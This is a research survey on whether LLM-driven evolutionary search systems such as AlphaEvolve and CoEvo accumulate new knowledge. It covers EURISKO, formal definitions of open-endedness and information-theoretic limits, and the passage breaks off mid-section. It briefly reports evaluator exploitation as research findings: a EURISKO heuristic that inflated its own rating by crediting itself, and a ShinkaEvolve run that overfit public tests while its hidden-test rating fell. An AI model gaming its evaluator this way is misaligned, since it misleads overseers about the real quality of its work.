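# Whether search with large language models can accumulate new knowledge

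## What LLM-based search is and what is asked of it

In LLM-based search, a large language model (LLM) proposes solutions to a problem, an automatic test scores them, and the model receives some of the scored solutions before it proposes more. A proposed solution, or candidate, is usually a program, but it can also be a formula or an attempted proof. Researchers use the method to look for mathematical constructions, faster algorithms, and heuristics, which are rules of thumb that work well without any guarantee. The best-known systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, come from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists open-source counterparts such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

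LLM-based search belongs to evolutionary computation, a field that improves a population of candidates by varying them and keeping the better ones. The language model makes the new candidates, which are often algorithms themselves, and an ordinary program controls everything else. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 152 papers by what the model does: translating a problem into mathematics, optimising on its own, filling one role inside a conventional algorithm, or choosing and writing whole algorithms.

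Researchers still disagree about whether such a system learns anything as it runs. A long search can produce a record result even if the model draws only on knowledge from its training at every step. The search could also, in principle, build up new knowledge that makes the next discovery easier.

### One turn of the loop

One of the test problems in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is to pack 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Before the search starts, a person supplies an evaluator, the program that scores candidates. Here the evaluator runs the candidate, reads off the 26 centres and radii, checks that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and returns the sum of the radii.

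The person also supplies a first candidate, which can be crude. Twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 fit in a five-by-five grid, and their radii add up to 2.5. The last circle fits in the gap between four neighbours, with a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, which brings the total to about 2.541. One turn of the loop might then go as follows.

1. The system picks a parent program from the archive, the stored set of scored candidates, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
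2. It builds a prompt out of the task description, these programs with their scores, and a request to improve the parent.
3. The model replies with an edit. It might replace the fixed grid with a routine that shifts the centres a little at a time and lets the radii differ.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent, which gives a new candidate. In evolutionary terms this is a mutation.
5. The evaluator runs the new candidate. If circles overlap, the candidate fails. Suppose it is valid and scores 2.60.
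6. The program and its score go into the archive, and the next prompt may contain both the 2.541 program and the 2.60 program.

AlphaEvolve's search on this problem ended at 2.635, just above the previous record of 2.634.

If the system always picks the top scorer in step 1, its archive soon fills with near-copies, but if it picks at random, it makes poor use of its good ideas. AlphaEvolve's archive combines elements of two older techniques, MAP-Elites and island models. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate of each of many types, while island models keep several populations that evolve mostly apart.

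Most such systems use a model whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed during the search. Each call to the model therefore starts from the same state, and anything the model worked out in an earlier call is lost unless the system saved it. Let θ be the weights and Aₜ the archive after t steps. The model samples the next candidate c from p_θ(c | prompt(Aₜ)), and the system adds c and its score to Aₜ to form Aₜ₊₁. Because only A changes, if the model proposes better programs at step 5,000 than at step 1, the improvement must come from the contents of the prompt or from luck.

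According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, AlphaEvolve saves the scores and some "descriptive structural insights" to its database after each evaluation, and adds the program to the pool for selection. It can also keep a second database of instructions that its language model has written for its own prompts, and these instructions evolve alongside the programs.

### From EURISKO to AlphaEvolve

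The idea of a program that stores what it learns about searching is much older than language models. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that discovered mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of Lisp code, guided by heuristics he had written. It did well until its concepts' definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, after which useful alterations became rare. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's limit to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

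The successor, EURISKO, was meant to find new heuristics. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored each heuristic as an editable record in the same format as its other concepts, so that heuristics could examine and rewrite other heuristics. Its best-known success came in a tournament of the war game Traveller, whose players design fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles and turned the differences between winning and losing fleets into design heuristics. One very general heuristic recommended nearly extreme choices, such as 96 ships where the limit was 100. The fleet won in 1981. The organisers then changed the game's rules, which made many of the designs illegal or useless, but the nearly-extreme heuristic still applied. EURISKO used it to design a ship for a new fleet, which won in 1982.

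Here knowledge from one problem did help with another, closely related one. Lenat also contributed a lot himself. He entered 146 concepts for the game, removed bad heuristics after about every 12 hours of machine time, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

EURISKO stalled in elementary mathematics. Over about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven were heuristics that Lenat considered valuable, but none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He suspected that the field was too well explored, or that the program's representation of mathematics was too rigid. Another heuristic reached nearly the highest possible rating because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. This is an early case of evaluator exploitation, which means scoring well through a feature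 of the evaluator without solving the intended problem. For each new field, people also had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics by hand. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, this is why Lenat moved on to Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts.

Lenat had noticed that a random change to a large program usually produces an error. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) traces the difficulty to the number of possible edits, which explodes at the level of single characters. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) got around this by using a language model to make the edits. Training data for such models includes records of programmers changing code, so the model can make changes that a person would plausibly make. The system gave the model a program and a generic description of an edit, such as "made changes to the code", and used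 the result as a mutation. It produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots, a domain absent from the original model's pre-training. Lehman and colleagues then trained a new model on these programs, which stored what the search had found in the model's weights and enabled it to supply a suitable walker for a given terrain.

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced in 2023, did not update the model's weights and relied on the archive. According to Novikov and colleagues, it evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, needed millions of samples from a small model, and included only earlier solutions in the prompt. AlphaEvolve edits files of hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. Its prompts can also include scores, program output, equations and whole research papers.

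FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve does better as its models improve. AlphaEvolve may rely more on what its models already know, or stronger models may be better at learning from the programs in their prompts. This comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### New knowledge or old knowledge

In *CoEvo*, Guo, Zhang and Lin (2024) describe a system that adds a library of written ideas to the loop. They ask, "Can LLMs uncover new knowledge rather than merely replicate existing information?" They also ask whether LLMs can summarise and develop knowledge so that a search can continue without a fixed end. They think the usual ways of strengthening a model, such as fetching documents into its prompt or training it further on a specialised field, mainly help it reuse prior knowledge.

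A search can find something new without accumulating knowledge. For example, a model that knows standard optimisation routines from its training may, after thousands of attempts, find a combination of them that packs circles better than anyone has before. The packing is new, but if every attempt drew on the same knowledge, whether from training or supplied to the model, and the search added nothing to it, the process was static reuse. To accumulate knowledge, the system must keep what it has learned in a form that makes later discoveries easier, or makes possible some that were out of reach.

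Discussions of accumulation often run together four things that need different evidence.

- **Retention** means that the system keeps something. The 2.60 program is still in the archive a thousand steps later, and a look at the archive is enough to confirm it.
- **Reuse** means that later candidates depend on what the system kept. To test for it, one can delete the 2.60 program and see whether later progress suffers.
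- **Transfer** is a gain on one problem from knowledge acquired on another. If the work on 26 circles helps, a search on 32 circles should reach a given score sooner than a search that starts fresh.
- **Compounding** is accumulation in which each round's gains help to produce the next round's gains. A test has to follow several rounds and check that removing an early gain also shrinks the later ones.

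EURISKO's nearly-extreme rule counts as transfer, though between similar problems and with human help. EURISKO let heuristics rewrite heuristics in the hope that gains would compound, but its results in mathematics showed little sign of this.

### Why a rising score settles so little

Reports on LLM-based search usually plot the best score so far against the number of candidates. That curve can never fall, and more candidates alone tend to raise it, even when the system reuses nothing from earlier ones. Suppose the model gets the same starting prompt every time, and each answer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the record. The chance that at least one of n answers beats it is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 answers and over 99% for 5,000.

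A comparison run can rule out this explanation. Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the model the same initial program at every step, using a matrix multiplication problem and a sphere-packing problem. The full system did clearly better on both, averaged over three runs. This is good evidence that the model reuses stored programs within a search. It isn't evidence about transfer between problems, because neither search used work from the other.

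Even when reuse is established, the source of a gain can be unclear. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) list several possibilities: a new algorithmic structure, better settings for an existing method, a recombination of ideas the model already had, or overfitting to quirks of the evaluator. They recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks. On one programming-contest problem, a ShinkaEvolve run improved its score on the public tests while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. They also found that about 30% of the lines of code added during search were exact copies of lines the same search had deleted earlier. Some of these restorations may have been sensible repairs, but such a high share suggests that these systems often repeat earlier work even when a record of it exists.

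### Where a system can keep what it learns

The archive is the simplest store, but it holds finished attempts, so with each prompt the model has to work out again why one program beat another. Written memory consists of notes, ideas or lessons that the system saves as text and later puts back into prompts, as in CoEvo's library. A note such as "let the circles near the corners differ in size" could help with many packing problems, while the program that led to it may fit only one.

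A system can also train its findings into the model's weights, as Lehman and colleagues did. Novikov and colleagues mention this only as a natural next step for AlphaEvolve. A system could improve its own code as well. Lenat let EURISKO modify its own control code, and reported that the attempts always ended in bugs. AlphaEvolve has had some success improving the systems it depends on. It sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models that proposes its candidates, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months.

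The set of problems can grow as well. EURISKO's heuristics added tasks to its own agenda, so one finding could lead to a new line of work. In AlphaEvolve, a person sets the problem and the evaluator, so part of the learning stays with that person, who may get better results from a later run by writing a better evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer the system towards valid solutions.

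No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can define what counts as open-ended search and establish what a fixed model could reach. Experiments that remove a memory can isolate reuse within one search, and the same design applied across a series of problems can detect transfer. Comparisons with simpler methods, such as drawing many independent samples, test whether the loop contributes anything. Studying compounding requires observing, over several rounds, systems that update their weights, code or tasks. In mathematics, a proof or a calculation can confirm a discovery, but confirmation alone does not show whether the result was already known, whether anyone understands why it holds, or whether finding it made the next discovery easier.

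## Definitions of open-endedness and knowledge, and the theoretical limits of a fixed model

An open-ended system keeps producing results that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. The term became prominent in artificial life, a field that studies evolution by simulating it. Most of these simulations soon stop producing anything qualitatively new, and researchers have long tried to work out what natural evolution has that their programs lack.

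The definition of open-endedness has to be precise, because "it keeps finding new things" could describe a system that builds on its own findings, a model that repeats material from a very large training set, or a random number generator.

### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness in terms of prediction. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as programs, proofs or game strategies. An observer uses the first t artifacts to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures the prediction's error, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss over any randomness in the artifacts.

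The system shows novelty if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose the observer stops learning after some number of artifacts. However hard a given later artifact is to predict, a harder one comes after it. The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The more of the sequence the observer has seen, the better it predicts any given later artifact. A system is open-ended for an observer if both conditions hold. Hughes and colleagues offer this definition as a formal version of the researcher Lisa Soros's remark that an open-ended system surprises its observers "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

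A loss of T − t satisfies both conditions. Now suppose the system produces no new surprises after artifact 100, so the loss is max(0, min(T, 100) − t). The table gives both losses for an observer who has seen 10 artifacts and one who has seen 40.

| Loss | Artifacts seen | Artifact 50 | Artifact 100 | Artifact 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T − t | 10 | 40 | 90 | 190 |
| T − t | 40 | 10 | 60 | 160 |
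| max(0, min(T, 100) − t) | 10 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| max(0, min(T, 100) − t) | 40 | 10 | 60 | 60 |

With the first loss, later artifacts are always harder to predict, and seeing 30 more artifacts lowers the loss on each prediction by 30. With the second loss, artifact 200 and every later one are no harder to predict than artifact 100, so the sequence is not novel. An observer who has seen the first 100 artifacts predicts the rest perfectly, so seeing more can't improve its predictions.

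Hughes and colleagues use a noisy television to illustrate the two ways a system can fail to be open-ended. If the television shows uniform random noise, the observer gradually learns that every pixel value is equally likely. The observer still cannot predict the picture in detail, but later frames are no harder to predict than the present one, so the television is learnable but not novel. If someone keeps switching it to channels with arbitrary new patterns of noise, each switch may surprise the observer. But seeing earlier channels does not help the observer predict the next one, so the television is no longer learnable.

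This form of learnability is very strict because every additional artifact has to improve every prediction, so one misleading candidate would disqualify a whole search. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which a longer history may make a prediction worse, but only with a probability below some small δ.

The formulas also count some plainly uninventive processes as open-ended. One example is a random walk, in which a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at random at every step. After t steps, the best forecast of its position at step T is its present position, and the expected squared error of that forecast is T − t. These losses match the first two rows of the table, so the walk is open-ended for an observer who scores forecasts by squared error. This observer learns nothing from a longer history except the number's current position.

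The definition also sets no minimum amount of novelty. If the variance halves with each step, so that step s has variance 2⁻ˢ, the loss becomes 2⁻ᵗ − 2⁻ᵀ. Both conditions still hold, yet after ten artifacts no future one has an expected loss above 0.001. A search whose results change by ever smaller amounts could qualify in the same way. A system that meets the definition may therefore have produced very little of value, and much depends on the choice of loss. Hughes and colleagues accept this dependence and treat the interesting features of an artifact as the ones the observer has chosen to predict.

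### How the verdict depends on the observer

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to show that the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A mouse might find every design unpredictable and learn nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both novel and learnable, while an alien with far greater knowledge would understand them all and find none of them new. The only restriction on the observer is that it must fix the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent others, and find those novel and learnable.

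Their main positive example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Expert players improve by studying its play, yet it keeps finding strategies that beat them. An oracle that knew perfect play would find nothing new in its games, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn more from them. Even an open-ended system can have large gaps in its knowledge. Other researchers found simple strategies, which amateurs can learn, that defeat strong Go programs of this type.

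A human reader could also find a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia open-ended, given articles in a suitable order. Some articles would be more surprising than anything before them, and earlier ones would help with later ones. This would last until the reader's memory filled up, since someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. The snapshot would not change, so a system can be open-ended for a human observer while it does nothing but static reuse. A search can also accumulate knowledge without being open-ended. It might save a good rule for placing circles near corners, use it to solve twenty packing problems faster, and then run out of packing problems, which would soon end its sequence of results.

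For practical use, Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon τ and call a system finitely open-ended if the conditions hold for t and T below τ. The last artifacts before the horizon must be exempt from the novelty condition, since no harder artifact can follow them. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to limits on the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network. The 26-circle problem is much narrower than AdA's world and has a best possible score, so an observer who cares only about scores will eventually stop seeing large surprises, however good the search is.

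POET, another of their examples, comes closer to accumulation. It evolves simulated environments together with agents that learn to cope with them, and periodically moves agents between environments. Some agents eventually master environments that direct training could not solve, by building on skills acquired in other environments. POET will also level off, once its agents can handle every terrain that its format for describing environments can express.

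Older definitions set conditions on the system instead of the observer. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions, using an artificial world called Chromaria. As Hughes and colleagues summarise them, individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, evolution must create new opportunities to meet it, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their encoding must not limit how complex they can become.

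AlphaEvolve arguably meets two of these conditions when it works on circle packing. Its evaluator rejects invalid programs, and a general-purpose programming language sets no fixed limit on complexity. But a new packing program has no world to interact with, and the program doesn't change the task for those that follow it. A forest, by contrast, creates niches for climbing species and fruit-eating animals. A search with a fixed evaluator creates no new niches, so on this account its progress should eventually stop unless someone supplies a new problem.

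Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found no consensus on what separates open-ended learning from related ideas such as lifelong learning. Their elementary definition requires only that, at any point, the process will later produce something the observer considers new. They then focus on agents that acquire a growing repertoire of skills for reaching goals. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on could meet the elementary definition, since it never repeats a number. It would fail the stricter definition of Hughes and colleagues once the observer worked out the rule. The stricter definition is more useful for judging a search, because a long list of candidates that differ only in their details would not count as endless novelty.

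### When an output counts as knowledge

A definition of open-endedness does not settle what knowledge is, because a predictable sequence can contain knowledge and an unpredictable one may contain none. The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism. No number of observations can prove a general theory, but a single observation can count against it. Scientists therefore propose theories and try to refute them, and the theories that survive are knowledge, though always provisionally.

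The physicist David Deutsch built on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that its details can't be changed without losing its account of the facts. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons and implies that they are opposite in the two hemispheres. In a myth that attributes the seasons to a grieving goddess, one could change the goddess or her motive and the myth would fit the seasons just as well. Hughes and colleagues rely on Deutsch when they argue that an open-ended superhuman system would have to "create, refute and refine its own explanatory knowledge" in contact with a source of evidence.

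LLM-based search partly resembles this process, since its evaluator eliminates candidates that fail. But a candidate can score well without explaining anything. The coordinates of a record packing show that a sum of 2.635 is attainable, but they don't explain why the arrangement works. Deutsch also counts the adaptations in genes as knowledge, even though they explain nothing. A successful packing program is knowledge in roughly that sense, and it may be useful only for the problem it was selected to solve.

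Written memory comes closer to explanation, because a note can state a reason. For example, a system might record that circles near the corners should differ in size because equal ones leave gaps, and someone could criticise that claim and test it on other packings. In most loops, however, the evaluator scores only the programs, so a false note can stay in memory as long as the programs written with it happen to do well. A system that accumulates explanations in Popper's sense would need a way to test the notes too. Such a system could still store a sound explanation that nobody reads, so accumulating explanations doesn't guarantee that people understand the results.

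In her work on creativity, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and she described three ways of producing either. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities inside an accepted style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible under the old ones, as when mathematicians dropped Euclid's parallel postulate and obtained new geometries.

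In the packing search, a program that joins a hexagonal starting layout to a standard optimiser is combinational, and adjusting the optimiser's settings is exploratory. A transformational step might be to describe a packing by listing which circles touch, then solve for the coordinates. But a general-purpose programming language could express such a program from the start. In that sense, nothing a search writes lies outside its space, and Boden's transformational category seems to be empty. The category can have members if "impossible" means impossible to find with the available effort.

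### Changing the vocabulary of a search

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) distinguish searching within a frame from changing the frame, where a frame consists of the concepts, the permitted solutions and the standard of success. One of their examples is negative numbers, which let mathematicians carry out operations that had been impermissible. They call the difficulty of inventing such concepts and keeping them for later use the "vocabulary gap".

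Their formal test concerns a new primitive, meaning a concept or operation added to the language in which a system writes solutions. Let D(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that the search can find within a fixed budget, and let D′(f) be that length once the primitive is available. If the search finds nothing within the budget, the length counts as infinite. For a family of tasks, the primitive has to meet two conditions:

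1. Its own length plus the sum of all the D′(f) is less than the sum of all the D(f).
2. For some tasks, D(f) is infinite and D′(f) is finite.

Suppose a search has solved ten packing problems with programs of 200 lines each. It then produces an 80-line routine that pushes overlapping circles apart, and each program shrinks to 150 lines. The total falls from 2,000 lines to 80 + 1,500 = 1,580. For a single problem, the routine would increase the total from 200 lines to 80 + 150 = 230. If the search can now solve a 50-circle problem that it previously failed to solve within its budget, the routine also meets the second condition.

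The first condition needs to be restricted to tasks that the search can solve both before and after the primitive is added. Otherwise, a single task that the search could not solve before makes the old total infinite, so any finite new total satisfies the condition. If the search still cannot solve some other task, both totals are infinite and the condition fails, however useful the primitive is.

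With this repair, the test comes close to defining accumulation across problems. The second condition covers discoveries that become possible. The first covers discoveries that become easier, but only roughly, because a short program is not always quick to find. An experiment could count the candidates needed to find a program instead of the lines in it.

Cao and Yang argue that current models inherit their concepts from training data and rarely decide for themselves when to add one. They claim that no current system that had never been exposed to mathematics would invent "number" after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people. This is a thought experiment, so it is weaker evidence than a test. They acknowledge an exception in DreamCoder, a system that solves programming tasks, turns recurring fragments of its solutions into library functions, and uses the larger library on later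 tasks. However, DreamCoder does this only within a formal language, with a fixed range of tasks and a supplied evaluator.

New vocabulary is not always new knowledge. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) sets out what a change of representation should achieve, such as better prediction in unseen conditions or an experiment that can tell rival explanations apart. By this standard, a new label that leaves every possible action unchanged is useless. An LLM can easily fill a library with such labels by giving impressive names to routines it would have written anyway.

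A system also needs a way to tell when its vocabulary is the problem. According to *Discovery Foundation Models*, if all the current hypotheses predict the same observation whatever the system does, generating more hypotheses is unlikely to help, and the system should examine its concepts or its measurements. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether a theory fits each set of observations separately while no single version of it fits them all without becoming too complex. One anomalous measurement would not be enough to show this.

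*ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) tests this distinction experimentally. It notes that computational discovery systems usually search within a fixed representation. Its benchmark compares agents that must work out how to represent their observations with agents that are given the representation, and the difference in their results measures how much harder the task is when agents must form the representation themselves. The same comparison would be informative for LLM-based search, where the person who writes the task description often supplies the key concepts.

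A system that invents a good concept must still recognise it as good, a difficulty Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. Sometimes the standard is clear but slow to apply, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In the harder case, the current evaluator cannot measure the concept's value because that value lies in problems nobody can yet state. If a packing program introduces a fruitful way of describing contacts between circles but scores 2.60 when the best program scores 2.63, its score includes no credit for the idea. An archive that preserves variety, as AlphaEvolve's does, may keep the program for a while. Cao and Yang also suggest populations of agents that retain apparently useless concepts until a use appears. This improves the odds that a good concept survives, but the system still cannot distinguish a concept that will later prove useful from a bad one.

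### The case that training sets the limit

All the knowledge in a fixed model before a search begins comes from its training. Some researchers conclude that such a model can pass on knowledge but not create any. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe large language models as cultural technologies that help people transmit what others have already worked out, rather than as intelligent agents. They compared models with children on tasks that required new tools or the discovery of new causal structures, and concluded that children could do things the models could not yet do. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu added that the models can summarise conventional wisdom but cannot evaluate it or improve on it as a young human can.

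Such a comparison can reveal a weakness in the models tested, but not a permanent limit. The word "yet" in the study's subtitle leaves open the possibility that later models will do better, and results from 2023 models are weak evidence about those of 2026. The comparison also provides little evidence about a model inside a search loop.

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues argued from their definition that the foundation models of the time (large models trained on broad data) were not open-ended. They compared such a model to the television that shows uniform noise. The model has learned a fixed distribution of data, so an observer who can model that data will eventually find nothing new. With a fixed prompt, the model also draws its answers from a fixed distribution. Once the observer has learned that distribution, later outputs are on average no harder to predict than earlier ones.

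Hughes and colleagues noted two exceptions, which are that developers retrain models on new data and that a model's output depends on its context. A system with an external measure of validity could use that context to recombine ideas without end. LLM-based search works this way, and the distribution of answers changes whenever the archive supplies a different prompt. The 2024 conclusion is now mainly of historical interest. It is correct for a model that always answers the same prompt, but it does not settle what the same model can do with an evaluator and an archive.

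Information theory offers an argument that does not depend on any particular generation of models. The data-processing inequality concerns an unknown fact W, data X that may contain information about it, and anything Y that someone computes from X without consulting W again. It states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If W is a fact about the world, X is the training data and Y is the model's output, then no amount of clever processing can make the output more informative about W than the training data were.

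Suppose someone picks one of 1,024 codes at random after a model's training has ended. The training data contain no information about the choice, so I(X; W) = 0, and neither does anything the model writes on its own. The model can still guess, and it will be right one time in 1,024, but it cannot identify which guess was right. The inequality is a theorem, so the conclusion is certain for any fact on which the training data have no bearing, such as the result of a truly unpredictable experiment.

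### What the evaluator adds

The theorem no longer applies in this form once an evaluator checks the guesses, because the evaluator has access to W. If it returns only "right" or "wrong", the first result provides on average about 0.011 of the 10 bits needed to identify the code. A system that stores its failed guesses needs about 512 tests on average, while one that stores nothing and keeps guessing at random needs about 1,024.

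A more informative evaluator could report whether the code is above a number chosen by the system. Each well-chosen query would then yield one bit, and ten answers would identify the code. This works only if the system keeps the answers and uses them to choose the next query, because without memory it would repeat its first query indefinitely.

If each test returns one of k possible results, n tests can add at most n × log₂ k bits to what the training data revealed. Most searches will stay far below this limit, but it shows that a loop with a fixed model can end up with information the model never had. When the evaluator is a laboratory experiment, this fully answers the data-processing argument, because the system as a whole can learn new facts even though the model is fixed.

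Mathematics is different because its evaluators do not observe anything. The best packing of 26 circles follows from the statement of the problem, and an observer with unlimited computing power could work it out from the evaluator's code. In Shannon's theory, information measures uncertainty about random outcomes, so a quantity that is already determined conveys no information. The data-processing inequality therefore places no limit on finding the best packing, and the evaluator adds no information in Shannon's sense. It does add the result of a computation that the model had not carried out.

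In mathematics, a fixed model is therefore limited by computing time. A language model assigns some probability, however small, to every possible sequence of tokens, the pieces of text from which it builds its output. Unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens, even a model with an unchanging prompt will eventually write any program that fits within its output length, though this may take longer than the age of the universe.

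Storing partial results can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a construction needs ten particular steps, and the model has an independent 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right. If it must produce all ten at once, it will need 10¹⁰ attempts on average. If the evaluator can confirm the steps one at a time and the archive keeps each confirmed step, the search needs about 10 attempts per step, or 100 in total, even though the model is no better at any step. This requires an evaluator that rewards partial progress. Many hard problems offer no such reward, so an attempt with nine correct steps may score no better than one with none.

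### What computation adds

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the puzzle that mathematics raises. Standard information theory implies that a deterministic computation cannot meaningfully increase the information in its input. Yet AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, started from the rules of its games and a short learning algorithm, without any human games, and ended with megabytes of weights that encode superhuman play. The paper traces the conflict to the theory's assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. The rules already contain the strategy for such an observer, but for an observer with limited computing power, the result of running a program for thousands of hours is very different from the program itself.

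They define information for an observer with a limited amount of computing time. Imagine sending someone a dataset X in two parts: a program P that captures its patterns, and then the details that the program fails to predict. Among all the programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises the total expected length,

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), which is the structure that the observer can extract. The other term, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random. A long string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes everything there is to learn about it. A strictly alternating string of zeros and ones has little of either.

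One theorem by Finzi and colleagues concerns pseudorandom generators, which are deterministic programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The Shannon entropy of an n-bit output from a k-bit seed is at most k bits. But for an observer limited to polynomial time, the standard mathematical notion of efficient computation, they prove that the entropy rises by nearly n − k bits. With a seed of 128 bits and an output of a million, the increase would be close to a million bits. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, as modern cryptography does.

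This proves that computation can create information for a bounded observer, but the information is noise. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the output of such a generator has almost no epiplexity. Under a similar assumption, they prove that datasets with ever more epiplexity exist, though the guaranteed amount grows only with the logarithm of the data's size. They call this very modest compared with what some natural data seem to contain.

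Finzi and colleagues support their claim that computation creates learnable structure with experiments on cellular automata. A cellular automaton of this kind is a row of black or white cells that all update at once, each following the same fixed rule based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, starting from random patterns, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens per rule. With rule 15, which produces simple periodic behaviour, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress, because the output was effectively random to them. With rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. The three programs are almost equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, so computation alone does not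 determine how much structure is produced.

A search loop is also a computation, and its result may be hard to predict. Thousands of scored packing programs could reveal regularities that were neither obvious from the evaluator's code nor familiar to the model. They could also resemble the output of rule 30, with scores that vary for reasons no feasible analysis would uncover. Finzi and colleagues show that finding such regularities is possible in principle, but the theory does not determine which outcome a given search will produce.

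Their result also applies less directly to a fixed model than to one that keeps training. In the automaton experiments, as in AlphaZero, the structure ended up in the weights. With a fixed model, it has to fit into a prompt, which has room for only a small part of the search's record. The arrangement of that record may matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Games with the position first were harder to predict, and given enough computing power, the models extracted more structure from them. This does not establish whether the order of examples in a prompt has a similar effect on a fixed model.

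Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts and does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. Their definitions also allow the epiplexity of a dataset to be conditional on an existing model, so that it counts only what someone who already has that model could still learn. This version fits the question of accumulation well because, applied to the archive of a finished search, it would separate structure the search produced from structure already in the model. Finzi and colleagues mention conditioning on a pretrained language model as a possibility but do not pursue it.

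## Experiments on written memory within one search

A researcher can test whether notes help a search by running it with and without the notes in the prompts. Systems that add notes usually change several other things at the same time, so the comparison rarely isolates the effect of the notes.

### How CoEvo writes and uses its notes

CoEvo searches for formulas and programs, and builds each candidate through an idea tree. The model first writes several rough ideas, which form the roots of the tree. It then develops them over several levels, prompted at each level with ideas from the previous level and the evaluator's feedback. If the task is to find an equation for the acceleration of a swinging object, a root idea might be that friction grows with speed. If the resulting formula fits badly at high speeds, the model might propose at the next level that friction grows with the cube of speed.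 Guo and colleagues fix the number of ideas per level, so the tree does not grow exponentially. The model expresses each solution in words, as a mathematical formula and as Python code, and the evaluator runs the code.

The written memory is a library of at most 30 ideas, which works in three steps.

1. When a new candidate improves the score, the system asks the model to state the main idea behind the improvement, and stores the answer as a short definition with a description.
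2. To limit repetition, the system turns each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups ideas whose lists are similar.
3. When the model starts a new candidate, its prompt includes random ideas from each group, for variety. When it develops an existing idea within a tree, the prompt includes the stored ideas most similar to that one.

This library sits inside an ordinary evolutionary loop. The model makes small or large changes to one parent, or combines two parents into a candidate that is similar to them or deliberately different, and the best candidates survive.

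The model writes notes only about improvements, so the library doesn't record failures such as "friction proportional to speed does not fit". As in most such loops, nothing tests whether the notes are correct. If the model changed three things at once and the score rose, it may credit the wrong change in its note.

### CoEvo and LLM-SR on four equations

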